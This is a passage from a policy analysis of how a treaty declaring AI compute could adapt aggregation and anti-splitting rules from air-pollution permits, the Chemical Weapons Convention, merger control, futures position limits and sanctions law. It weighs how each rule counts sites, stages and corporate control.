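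The federal government might also try to stop the San Antonio case. In June, the Justice Department intervened to have another suit dismissed, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. The civil rights organisation NAACP had brought that suit against Elon Musk's company xAI over 27 gas turbines near Memphis. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported the suit in April. It concerns missing permits rather than one site divided among several permits.

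### Caps on what a plant may emit

An owner can also stay below a threshold by accepting a cap. Regulators count a source's "potential to emit", which is what it would emit at full capacity all year unless an enforceable limit prevents that. Suppose a set of engines would emit 300 tons running all 8,760 hours of the year. If the permit limits them to 1,400 hours, their potential falls to about 48 tons and they stay below a 50-ton threshold. Lawyers call such a source a "synthetic minor source". The arrangement is legitimate because the owner gives up the extra running hours.

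But the cap has to be enforceable in practice. The San Antonio groups argue that the Texas permits set annual totals without the operating limits, pollution controls or monitoring needed to enforce them. They calculate that if the caps don't count, the Omicron Drive campus could emit 3,447 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 23 times the permitted total. This is a worst case that assumes the gas engines run all year and the diesel generators run for a tenth of it.

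Many other Texas data centres have permits just below a threshold. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build...*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, identified 38 that had received minor permits since 2024. More than half had estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under the level that requires a fuller review. Like a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, these estimates don't prove evasion, because the law lets owners accept a cap below the threshold and many will naturally choose the highest one allowed.

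### Projects built in stages

A separate rule covers owners who enlarge a site in steps. A change to an existing major source needs a new permit only if it increases emissions by a significant amount, so an owner could otherwise avoid one by dividing a big expansion into several small ones. EPA adds the changes together if they are "substantially related", meaning that they depend on each other technically or economically, or that one would lose much of its value without the other. Changes don't meet this test just because they happen at about the same time or serve the same general business. EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, though evidence can overturn this.

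Floodlight describes a possible case at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. The developers obtained minor permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators in 2024. The next year they applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, said this might violate the agency's aggregation policies and that all the equipment belonged in one permit. Crusoe, the developer, said the first ten turbines would only provide backup power, which doesn't explain why it applied in two stages. But demand for AI computing grew so fast in those years that the developers may have genuinely changed their plans. The main evidence against this is promotional material about securing 1.2 gigawatts of power, but it dates from May 2025, after the first permits.

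### Adding up units in the European Union

EU law starts from the installation, meaning a technical unit together with any directly associated activities that have a technical connection with it on the same site. The emissions trading directive of 2003 adds up the rated heat input of all the combustion units in an installation and generally applies above 20 megawatts. Rated capacity is easier to check than annual emissions because nobody has to predict running hours. But units below 3 megawatts don't count, so an installation with five 5-megawatt boilers is covered while one with ten 2.5-megawatt boilers isn't, although both total 25 megawatts. A similar exemption for small groups of chips would let owners avoid the threshold by splitting their compute into groups small enough to be exempt. A more useful model for compute is the rule in the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 that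 treats separate combustion plants as one if the regulator judges that they could have shared a chimney.

### Cables instead of fences

The industrial grouping is the easiest of the three elements to adapt to compute. Its purpose is to keep unrelated activities out of the total, and a compute clause can do that by counting only AI chips above a stated performance. The clause shouldn't sort chips by their declared use, because an owner can switch them from inference to training by loading different software, which is much faster than converting a factory to another industry.

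Support facilities also have a counterpart in AI. One site may run a model to produce practice answers while another trains on them. The first site might do most of the computing, so a rule that counted only the training site would miss most of it.

Adjacency is much harder to replace, because physical distance has little to do with whether chips can work together. A signal takes about 2 microseconds to cross a quarter of a mile of optical fibre and about 65 to cross the eight miles to Summit's farthest well. The amount of data the connection can carry and how often the sites need to exchange it matter more. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which a connection of one gigabit per second carries in 160 seconds. Sites that had to exchange the whole model every few seconds couldn't use such a connection. With the newer training methods that Kryś and colleagues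 describe, sites exchange data far less often. If they exchanged the whole model once an hour, the transfer would take less than 5% of the time. A clause that joined only sites with very fast connections would therefore go out of date as the methods improved.

The drafter could borrow the idea of the shared chimney and count sites as one if they could work on the same job, whether or not they do now. This would also cover owners who reconfigure their networks between inspections, which is much easier than laying a pipeline. But almost every data centre has an internet connection, so this test would join nearly all of them. The oil industry gave the Sixth Circuit much the same warning.

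For compute, that result isn't absurd as long as one party controls all the sites. Air pollution does most of its harm near the source, which is a good reason to count by place, but a model's capabilities don't depend on where its chips are. For inference, the sites don't even need to be connected, since ten small sites running copies of one model can do as much work as one large site. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, but the distance between sites is a poor reason to leave chips out of a total.

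A compute clause also shouldn't copy the Clean Air Act test's requirement that all three conditions be met, because an owner can avoid aggregation by failing any one of them. Ten companies sharing one hall would avoid it because they lack common control, and one company with ten distant buildings would avoid it because the buildings aren't adjacent. A clause that required only a shared site or a shared controller would cover both cases. It would also cover a rented hall with ten unrelated tenants, but the operator could file one declaration listing them all. Grouping unrelated tenants would be an unreasonable burden for a pollution permit, which involves expensive equipment and a public process, but a tolerable one for a declaration.

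Drafters who still want to join sites by their network links will have to decide how to count chains of sites. Suppose the clause requires a declaration above 16 H100-equivalents, and four sites with 5 each are linked in a row. A rule based on EPA's hubs would leave all four undeclared, because no site and its immediate neighbours have more than 15 between them, even though the whole row has 20. EPA objected that long chains add paperwork without cleaning the air, but that objection doesn't apply here, because all 20 can contribute to one training run. If one party controls the row, the clause should count all of it. If the sites have different controllers, the clause needs to limit how far the chain extends, since otherwise it would count the whole internet as one site.

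EPA's reasoning about Meadowbrook suggests that control should depend on who can decide what the chips do. A landlord who supplies the building, electricity and cooling but has no say over the software wouldn't have control in that sense. A compute clause can go further than EPA did and include companies with strong influence, because those companies would only have to report the chips, not change how anyone uses them.

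### Caps, stages and movable equipment for compute

A hardware threshold works like potential to emit, since it counts what the chips could do rather than what they did. If a firm holds 24 H100-equivalents and promises to use only 16, it should still declare 24 unless the authority can check the limit at any time. Removing eight would actually limit the firm, though the authority would need to know where they went. A promise not to connect two sites is harder to check because an inspector would have to monitor the network constantly. That monitoring would probably reveal more about the firm's business than a declaration would.

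A compute threshold needs less protection against building in stages, because it applies to the total installed. If a firm installs 10 H100-equivalents and later adds another 10, it crosses a threshold of 16 when the second batch arrives. But a firm that always planned to install 20 wouldn't have to declare anything until then, and the neighbours at Abilene found that objecting after construction had started was of little use. To require advance notice, a treaty would have to count planned capacity, using evidence such as electricity contracts and building permits, and would need something like the "substantially related" test to decide which plans to count together.

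The San Antonio dispute over 50 or 100 tons shows that changing a threshold can cause problems. A compute authority will probably have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, perhaps more than once. If old sites kept the old threshold, owners would have a reason to build early and expand later. Since a declaration is a small burden, the clause could apply the new threshold to everyone after a few months' notice.

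Equipment that moves is another gap. The law firm Frantz Ward reported in *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as "Mobile Sources"* (May 2026) that EPA was considering whether portable or truck-mounted turbines could count as mobile rather than stationary sources, which might free them from stationary-source permits. EPA has been stricter about temporary turbines, which have lighter rules if they run for less than 24 months. According to the law firm Clark Hill, an owner can't avoid the permit by replacing one temporary turbine with another. Chips are easier to move than turbines, and some data centres already come in shipping containers, so a compute clause limited to permanent buildings would leave an obvious loophole.

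The drafters should write out whatever definition they choose in full. Treaty interpretation also begins with the ordinary meaning of words, so a government that wanted a narrow reading of "adjacent" could make the Sixth Circuit's argument. Different readings in different countries would do more damage than the split between American courts did, because a country that read the word narrowly could attract data centres whose owners didn't want to declare them. No national court could make the other parties follow its reading, so the treaty would need a body whose interpretation binds all of them.

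## Counting by plant or by plant site, with the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest existing model for an international compute declaration. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals that go into them also have ordinary industrial uses, so its 193 member states must declare factories that handle more than set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit some of these factories. The thresholds apply to each plant for some kinds of chemical and to the whole factory for others. This difference determines whether an owner can stay below a threshold by dividing production between buildings.

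### Units, plants and plant sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three sizes of facility, each inside the next. A unit is the combination of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a building or area that is "relatively self-contained" and holds at least one unit, along with supporting facilities such as storage and a laboratory. A plant site is the "local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control", including shared services such as offices, warehouses and waste treatment.

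"One operational control" concerns who runs the site rather than who owns it, but the Annex doesn't define the phrase beyond that. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) ask for extra details if a subcontractor or subsidiary runs one of the plants, so the UK evidently doesn't treat that plant as a separate site for this reason alone. The Annex also sets no maximum distance for "local". Unlike the US test for air pollution, the definition doesn't depend on the type of industry, but it does require both a shared place and shared control, so two distant factories run by the same company are two plant sites.

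### From the company to The Hague

The Convention binds governments, so companies don't report to the OPCW directly. Each state has a National Authority that collects information from companies and files the country's declarations. In India, plant sites submit their forms to the National Authority, which files them with the OPCW, according to the authority's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. In the UK, a company receives a legal notice requiring it to declare, and it is an offence to ignore the notice without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

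States must submit declarations about the previous year by the end of March. For the chemicals of most concern, they must also declare the coming year's plans 60 days before the year starts, and any additional activity at least five days before that activity begins.

All this depends on governments having the necessary laws. In a review of national legislation as of July 2025, the OPCW (2025) counted 130 states whose laws covered all the basic measures, 36 whose laws covered some, and 27 with no legislation. Some of the 27 probably have little chemical industry to declare. States that file declarations are often late. According to the OPCW's (2025) report on 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that declared past activities that year met the deadline.

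### Thresholds for declaring and inspecting

The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1, which has separate rules, contains chemical weapons and their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 contains other high-risk chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. States must also declare factories that make large amounts of unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most carbon compounds with a definite name and formula. The threshold is lower for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because many chemical weapons contain these elements.

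| Chemical | Declaration required above | Counted for | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | Each plant | 10 kg at one plant |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | Each plant | 1 tonne at one plant |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | Each plant | 10 tonnes at one plant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Each plant | 200 tonnes across the site |
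| Unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | Each plant | 200 tonnes at one plant |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | Whole site | 200 tonnes across the site |

The quantities are yearly. For Schedule 2, the Chemical Weapons Convention counts processing and consumption as well as production, and covers the previous three years and planned activity for the next one. For the other chemicals in the table, only production counts.

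Inspection thresholds are mostly higher than declaration thresholds because an inspection is a much greater burden than a declaration. The exception is the 200-tonne threshold for other organic chemicals, where every site above the threshold is open to inspection. The higher thresholds make the most difference for Schedule 2, where the OPCW could inspect only 229 of the 457 declared facilities at the end of 2024. It could inspect 374 of the 400 declared for Schedule 3 and 4,441 of the 4,617 declared for other organic chemicals. Including Schedule 1, states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection.

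The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year, 137 of them at sites making other organic chemicals. At that rate it would need 32 years to visit each of those sites once. The declarations therefore need to be accurate, but many have gaps. After 108 of the 200 inspections, the OPCW recommended adding information to the declaration. In three more cases, inspectors arrived at a site that had appeared open to inspection only because of errors in its declaration.

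### Three plants on one site

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals only for sites "that comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. Suppose a site has three plants, each making 25 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical a year. The state doesn't have to declare the site, even though it makes 75 tonnes in total, because no single plant makes more than 30.

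Now suppose that each plant makes 80 tonnes of an ordinary organic chemical instead. No plant comes near 200 tonnes, but the Chemical Weapons Convention applies this threshold to "plant sites that" produced the chemicals. The site produced 240 tonnes, so the state must declare it, even if each plant made a different chemical. (A site that makes nothing but explosives or hydrocarbons is exempt.)

The Schedule 3 threshold seems to apply to each plant separately, although its wording could also cover three plants that make 75 tonnes between them, since together they are "plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. The Annex also requires details of "each plant" that meets the description, which makes more sense if plants meet it individually. The rule for organic chemicals applies the 200 tonnes to the site and the 30 tonnes of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals to its plants, which shows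 that the drafters could specify a site-wide total when they wanted one. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) supports the plant-by-plant reading, because its summary of the thresholds uses "aggregate for the plant site" only for the 200 tonnes.

The UK nevertheless adds up production across the whole site. In its guidance's example, a company with three plants making 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare them because the total is 40 tonnes. The site with three 25-tonne plants would need a declaration in the UK but not in a country that followed the Annex literally. The UK government (2025) also adds plants together for Schedule 2, so three plants expecting to make 20, 25 and 15 kg need no declaration because their total of 60 kg is below the 100 kg threshold.

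The UK's reading is the better rule, though it is probably not what the Annex means. The OPCW's handbook doesn't settle which reading is correct, because it isn't binding and acknowledges that states have their own legislation. The difference between the readings does little harm here because the UK declares more than the Annex requires. It would matter much more if a state used its own reading to declare less.

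The plant-by-plant test could also exempt a site from routine inspection. Seven plants making 29 tonnes each would produce 203 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, enough for an inspection. But the OPCW can routinely inspect only declared sites, and on the literal reading no plant is large enough to trigger a declaration.

### Counting walls

A plant-by-plant test depends on where one plant ends and the next begins. If the three 25-tonne production lines are in one building, they will usually be three units of one plant, and the state must declare 75 tonnes. If they are in three self-contained buildings, they will probably be three plants, and the state will have nothing to declare, even though the total is still 75 tonnes.

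The OPCW handbook lists confusion over the number of plants as one of the most common problems in declarations of organic chemicals. It advises treating a building with several sets of equipment as one plant. It adds that several integrated buildings can also be one plant, and that a company may use terms such as "plant" differently from the treaty.

Adding up the whole site removes most of this difficulty, but not all of it. Suppose a company makes 120 tonnes of one organic chemical and turns it into 120 tonnes of another. If both steps happen in one plant, only the final 120 tonnes count, and the site stays below the 200-tonne threshold. If the second step happens in another plant on the site, the company must count both amounts, and the total of 240 tonnes requires a declaration. Dividing the work between plants increases the total because of a 1997 decision by the member states on how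 to calculate it.

### Diluted chemicals

The original Annex also generally exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of a listed chemical from declaration, but left the member states to define the term. In 2000 they set the limit at 30% for Schedule 3 and for part B of Schedule 2. A hundred tonnes of a 40% mixture therefore count as 40 tonnes, while 1,000 tonnes of a 30% mixture don't count at all, although they contain 300 tonnes of the chemical.

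Member states didn't agree on concentration limits for the chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 until 2009, twelve years after the Convention took effect. Mixtures containing 1% or less of such a chemical are exempt from declaration. Between 1% and 10%, mixtures are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg or 1 tonne depending on the chemical. Within that range, this rule is better than a percentage alone because a large enough quantity must be declared even if it is dilute.

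States also agreed, in 2004, that production includes stable chemicals that a factory makes and uses up in one sequence without separating them out. Since nobody measures these directly, a Schedule 2 site may declare a calculated amount.

### National totals as a check

Besides declaring individual sites, each state must declare how much of every Schedule 3 chemical the country produced, imported and exported. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it must also declare how much the country processed and consumed. These totals don't identify companies, but they could reveal production that the site declarations miss. If the three 25-tonne plants were a country's only producers, the country would declare 75 tonnes of production but no sites, and the OPCW would have reason to ask where the chemical came from.

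This works only if the National Authority asks small producers for their figures. In the UK, a site below the 30-tonne threshold must still give the authority its basic quantities, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) confirms that the country applies no minimum to either schedule. Practice may differ elsewhere, because the OPCW's guidelines let each state decide how to collect its data. As of the 2022 handbook, states hadn't agreed any guidelines for national totals of Schedule 3 production. A state could therefore add up production from only its declared plants and leave out the missing 75 tonnes again.

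In a country with many producers, the check is weak even if the national total is complete, because Schedule 3 sites report their output only in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If a country declares a total of 700 tonnes and one site in that range, the site might have made anywhere from 200 to 700 tonnes, so an undeclared 75 tonnes wouldn't show up. The ranges protect commercial secrets, but they make it impossible to subtract the declared sites' output from the national total.

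### Two records of every shipment

Trade provides another check because two governments should report each transfer. The OPCW compares the exporter's figure with the importer's and writes to both governments if the figures don't match. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two sides' declarations didn't match for 567 of the 807, or 70%, and 89 countries were involved.

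Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent causes. The handbook mentions weak national laws, traders and customs officers who don't know the rules, different cut-offs for mixtures, and clerical errors such as confusing units of weight. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in two different years. States also understood "import" and "export" differently, so in 2008 they adopted voluntary guidelines that define both as physical movement across a border and exclude goods in transit. Discrepancies persisted, and when National Authorities met in November 2024, they were still exchanging advice on resolving them and discussing the role of customs (OPCW, 2025).

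With so many mismatches, the OPCW can't treat any one as strong evidence of a hidden shipment. The comparison is still useful because it gives the two governments a specific question to answer. By contrast, the handbook describes problems with national production figures as relatively infrequent. That may be partly because only one government reports each figure, so there is no second figure to compare it with.

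The comparison largely misses small transfers. If a country exports 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to each of ten others, its total of 250 tonnes is above the threshold, but it only has to list each destination as receiving less than 30 tonnes. An importer with no other supplies of the chemical doesn't have to declare its 25 tonnes at all.

### What would work for chips

The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds is worth copying. If the declaration threshold were 16 H100-equivalents, a tenfold gap like that of Schedule 2 would start routine inspections at 160. Owners and governments would be more willing to accept a low declaration threshold if it didn't bring inspectors to every small laboratory. But the rules must add up sites in the same way for both thresholds, or an owner could declare everything and still keep each site too small to inspect.

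National Authorities are also a sensible model, since governments are unlikely to let companies send details of their data centres straight to an international body. On the British forms, each company also names the other UK companies it bought listed chemicals from and sold them to, so that the authority can find businesses it didn't know about. A compute authority could ask companies who they bought chips from and sold them to.

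Transfer records should work better for chips than for chemicals, because chips can't be diluted and a shipment of 1,000 chips with serial numbers is easier to match than 40 tonnes of liquid. Serial numbers would also identify a shipment that crossed a border at the end of the year. Transit and resale would still cause problems, so the treaty should include binding definitions of import and export from the start.

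The rules on mixtures show the risk of exempting weak chips. If a clause exempted any chip with less than a quarter of an H100's capacity, an owner of 100 chips, each with a fifth of an H100's capacity, would have 20 H100-equivalents and nothing to declare. The owner of ten small boilers is in a similar position under the EU's emissions rules. Following the 2009 decision, the clause could instead exempt weak chips only while the owner's total remains small.

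A compute treaty shouldn't copy the plant-by-plant test. Under that test, a campus with ten self-contained halls of 16 H100-equivalents each would declare nothing, although it held 160 in total and a cable could join the halls. If the treaty counted by plant site instead, the campus would have to declare, but the same ten halls spread across ten towns still would not.

This gap matters less for the Convention than it would for a compute treaty. Chemical reactors in different towns can't work together on one batch. Small plants can still be dangerous if their products are brought together, but that means moving tonnes of material by road or rail, which takes time and leaves traces that an inspector could find. Ten groups of chips, however, can contribute to one model by exchanging data, and the finished model can then be copied anywhere with almost no effort.

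National totals wouldn't fill the gap, because they count chips by country rather than by owner. A total of 5,000 H100-equivalents in small undeclared sites could belong to a thousand laboratories or to one company. The totals also wouldn't reveal that a company had split its chips between two countries. To compile them, the authority would need figures from the holders that the threshold is meant to exempt, unless it could get those figures from chip sellers.

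The most useful part of the plant site definition is therefore "one operational control", without the requirement that everything be in one place. A compute rule would need to define the phrase more fully than the Convention does, because the operator of a data centre may not be the one who decides what the chips do.

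## Attributing compute to owners and controllers, with merger control, position limits and sanctions

A rule that adds up everything under one controller has to define control. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't define it, but several branches of economic law have had to, because companies own one another in chains, share joint ventures and hold assets through intermediaries. Merger law adds up the sales of a corporate group to decide whether a government must review a takeover. Futures law adds up a trader's contracts to enforce a limit on how many the trader can hold. Sanctions law adds up the stakes that blacklisted companies hold in another company.

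### Adding up a corporate group

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) requires companies planning a large merger or takeover in the EU to notify the European Commission and wait for its approval. The duty depends mainly on turnover, meaning yearly sales. It applies if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU, unless each company makes over two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. A second, lower set of thresholds covers deals between companies with substantial sales in at least three member states.

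A large company could easily avoid these thresholds if it could buy through a small subsidiary and count only the subsidiary's sales. Article 5(4) therefore adds up the whole group: the company making the deal, its subsidiaries, its parents, the parents' other subsidiaries, and any companies that members of the group hold jointly. One company is another's parent if it meets any of four tests:

- it owns more than half of the other's capital or business assets;
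- it can exercise more than half of the votes;
- it can appoint more than half of the board;
- it has the right to manage the other's affairs.

The total excludes sales between members of the group. A compute clause needs a similar rule so that chips one group company rents to another are counted only once in the group's total.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a "person" for merger purposes as an ultimate parent and everything it controls. Control of a company means holding at least 50% of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. For a partnership or other body without voting shares, control means a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the body is dissolved. In an example from *16 C.F.R. Part 801*, corporation A owns all of B, which owns 75% of C, so A is the ultimate parent of both. An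 individual can also be an ultimate parent. If a woman controls two otherwise separate companies, both count toward the same total, along with whatever her husband and their minor children hold.

American and EU rules treat a holding of exactly 50% differently. Under the American rule, half the votes is enough for control, so a joint venture with two equal owners belongs to both. The EU voting test requires more than half, so the venture counts as theirs only because they have a joint right to manage it.

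The American rule can also attribute a company to someone with a fairly small financial interest in it. In another FTC example, A is entitled to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each of these is entitled to a third of the profits of another partnership, E. A's share of E's profits is therefore only a third. But because A controls both partnerships, the rule credits A with their combined two-thirds and treats A as controlling E. This is the right result for compute if A can tell the two partnerships what to do. But a right to profits doesn't necessarily include a say over what a company's computers run, so a compute clause should rely on votes and management rights instead.

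Both systems treat state-owned companies leniently. The FTC rule doesn't combine two companies just because the same foreign state controls them, since it doesn't count the state as an "entity". The EU combines state-owned companies only if they share a centre of decision-making independent of the rest of the state, to avoid putting public companies at a disadvantage. If a compute treaty copied the FTC rule, a government could place 16 H100-equivalents in each of ten state companies and none would have to declare. The EU rule is better, but it would still treat the companies as separate if the government said that each made its own decisions.

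### Control without a majority

The EU uses a broader definition of control to decide the earlier question of whether a deal changes who controls a company at all. Under Article 3(2), control comes from rights, contracts or any other means that give someone "the possibility of exercising decisive influence". According to the European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone has used this influence or will use it, but the possibility must be real.

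A minority shareholder can have decisive influence if many of the other shareholders don't vote. For example, if an investor owns 40% of a company and owners of only 70% of the shares usually come to meetings, the investor casts 57% of the votes and will normally win. The Commission would look at past attendance and at whether the other large shareholders are linked to the investor. A shareholder also has control if it is the only one able to veto strategic decisions, even if it can't impose its own. In exceptional cases, control can come from economic dependence, such as a very important long-term supply contract combined with other links between the companies.

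The formal owner may be acting for someone else. If a company buys shares through an intermediary and decides how the intermediary uses them, the Commission attributes control to the company. The evidence can include who provided the money and whether the people involved are related. If a bank buys a business and holds it until the final buyer is ready, which the Commission calls "parking", the Commission treats the bank's purchase as the first step in the final buyer's acquisition. The FTC reaches a similar result by defining "hold" as beneficial ownership, so if records list a stockbroker as the owner of a client's shares, only the client holds them.

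These rules suit compute because a bank or leasing company may hold legal title to chips that an AI developer uses. The Commission says that purely financial arrangements, such as selling assets and leasing them back, don't normally change control. By the same reasoning, the developer, not the bank, should count the chips.

The EU test would work badly for ordinary rental, however, because it covers only lasting changes of control. The Commission has accepted eight-year contracts as long enough but rejected a three-year period. A customer renting 1,000 H100s and running them at 40% utilisation can perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A compute clause therefore has to attribute chips to whoever currently directs them, however short the contract.

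### Control of the asset

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at a set price on a later date. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader can hold in some markets, so that nobody can build up enough to manipulate the price. CFTC regulation 150.4 requires traders to add up the positions in all accounts where they control the trading or have an ownership interest of at least 10%. People who trade under an express or implied agreement must also add their positions together. CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, applies the same control and ownership tests, according to its *Position Limits* page.

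Unlike merger law, which concerns decisions at the company that owns an asset, the trading test concerns decisions about the asset itself. For compute, those would be decisions about what the chips run. The futures rule's provision on agreements would also be useful, for example if ten unrelated companies with 16 H100-equivalents each agreed to train one model together. Merger law would treat them separately because none would control another, whereas a clause modelled on the futures rule would count all 160 H100-equivalents together.

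The ownership test is much less precise. An investor with 10% of a company must count all of the company's positions, not a tenth of them, even if the investor has nothing to do with its trading. Regulation 150.4 therefore has several exemptions. One covers accounts run by an independent controller, typically a professional manager who trades without the owner's involvement. Another, described in a CFTC staff letter, generally lets an investor with 10% or more of a company leave out its positions if the two trade independently. The owner must file a notice, and a senior officer must certify that the conditions are met. An owner who forgets to file can still avoid a violation by filing within five business days of when it knew, or should have known, about the omission.

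Fund managers have objected to these rules from the start. Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation* reported that they worried about having to count the positions of companies in which their funds were only passive investors. In 2025 the fund industry association MFA called adding up positions across affiliates "complex and burdensome" and asked the CFTC to keep the temporary relief from parts of the rule that had been in place since 2017. The relief would save MFA's members money, so its view isn't neutral. But the CFTC's staff extended the relief that summer, this time until a future rule replaces it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025). The long delay in fully applying the rule suggests that the staff also found parts of it impractical.

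Drafters of compute rules should be careful with the exemption for independent management. It suits futures because position limits are meant to stop one trader from moving the market, and two desks that actually trade separately don't act as one trader. A compute declaration is about what an owner could do, and a parent that leaves its subsidiary alone this year could take over the subsidiary's chips next year. The exemption should therefore depend on whether the parent has the power to direct the chips, as in the EU test, and not on whether it currently uses that power.

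The CFTC's 2016 final rule also exempts cases where sharing the necessary information would break the law. The same problem would arise under a treaty if, for example, secrecy laws prevented a parent company from knowing how many chips its defence subsidiary had. Leaving those chips out would create a large gap, so the subsidiary could instead report directly to its government, which could add the figure to the parent's total without telling the parent.

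### Several owners added together

Merger and futures law add up what an owner controls, whereas the 50% rules in US sanctions and export control add up the stakes of a company's owners. The Treasury's sanctions office freezes the US property of people and companies on its list, and extends the freeze to any company in which they together own at least half.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a similar test for the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The test automatically extends the restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, "individually or in the aggregate", according to the Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). If one listed company owns 30% of a chip buyer and another owns 25%, the buyer is restricted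 because together they own 55%. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of A, and A owns half of B, both A and B are restricted, even though the listed company's financial share of B is only a quarter.

The Affiliates Rule was meant to close a loophole that let foreign companies get around export restrictions, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*. But the rule had been in force for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

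The rule was due to return in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed this until 10 January 2027. The rule was still suspended in early December. On the day the American extension took effect, China announced that it would extend the suspension of its own export controls on 16 US entities by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. Other chip controls also depend on more than the immediate customer. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips depends partly on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

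Six weeks is too short to show whether the 50% rule catches much evasion. There is also little evidence of how much it burdens exporters. The Bureau estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare them 245 licence applications, at about half an hour each, or roughly 120 hours in total. That estimate leaves out the work of finding out who owns each foreign customer, which is probably the larger burden, and any sales that exporters lose.

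The suspension shows that a government may trade away an attribution rule for something else it wants. If a compute treaty let each party define ownership for itself, any party could relax its definition in the same way, so the treaty itself should define ownership.

Adding owners' stakes together would catch some ventures that majority tests miss. Suppose three AI companies, each already above the declaration threshold, each own a third of a venture with 12 H100-equivalents. The venture is too small to declare by itself, and no owner has a majority. A rule like the one for the Entity List would require the venture to declare because companies above the threshold together own all of it. The rule would sometimes go too far, since two rivals with stakes of 30% and 25% may never agree on anything. That is a serious objection to using the rule for a freeze or an export restriction, but a much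 weaker one to using it for a declaration.

### Deals in stages

Merger law must also deal with companies that split a purchase over time. Suppose a buyer has worldwide sales of €6 billion, including €1 billion spread across the EU. It wants to buy another company's division, which has sales of €400 million, all in Germany. The buyer and the division each exceed the threshold of €250 million in EU sales, so the buyer must notify the Commission. If it bought the division in two halves with sales of €200 million each, neither purchase would meet the threshold alone.

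Article 5(2) prevents this by treating transactions between the same parties within two years as a single transaction, dated to the last one. The second purchase would therefore require a notification covering the full €400 million. The European Commission says the rule is meant to stop parties from splitting a sale to avoid review, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that this was their purpose. The rule applies even if the two purchases are in different industries.

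This simple rule doesn't apply if another buyer joins in only one of the transactions, so the parties could try to avoid it by bringing in a partner for the second transaction. The Commission would then have to show under a more general test that the transactions depend on each other, meaning that the parties wouldn't have carried out one without the other.

US merger law adds up purchases of shares and other assets differently. Under section 801.13, a buyer adds new shares to those it already holds in the same company, however long ago it bought them, so three purchases of 10% count as 30% at the third. For other assets, the rule adds up purchases from the same seller within 180 days. Under section 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or other device used to avoid notification and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. Because the law has both an aggregation rule and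 an anti-avoidance clause, neither has to cover every case.

### Finding the people behind a company

All these tests require someone to know who owns what. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or for whom a transaction takes place. The definition includes anyone with ultimate effective control over a company. Because the owner must be a human being, a bank can't stop its enquiries at a holding company. Under the FTC's definition, by contrast, a beneficial owner can be another company.

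Many countries require companies to report their beneficial owners to a register, often using a 25% ownership threshold alongside a test of control. With a threshold this high, a company owned equally by five people has no reportable owner unless at least one of them meets the control test.

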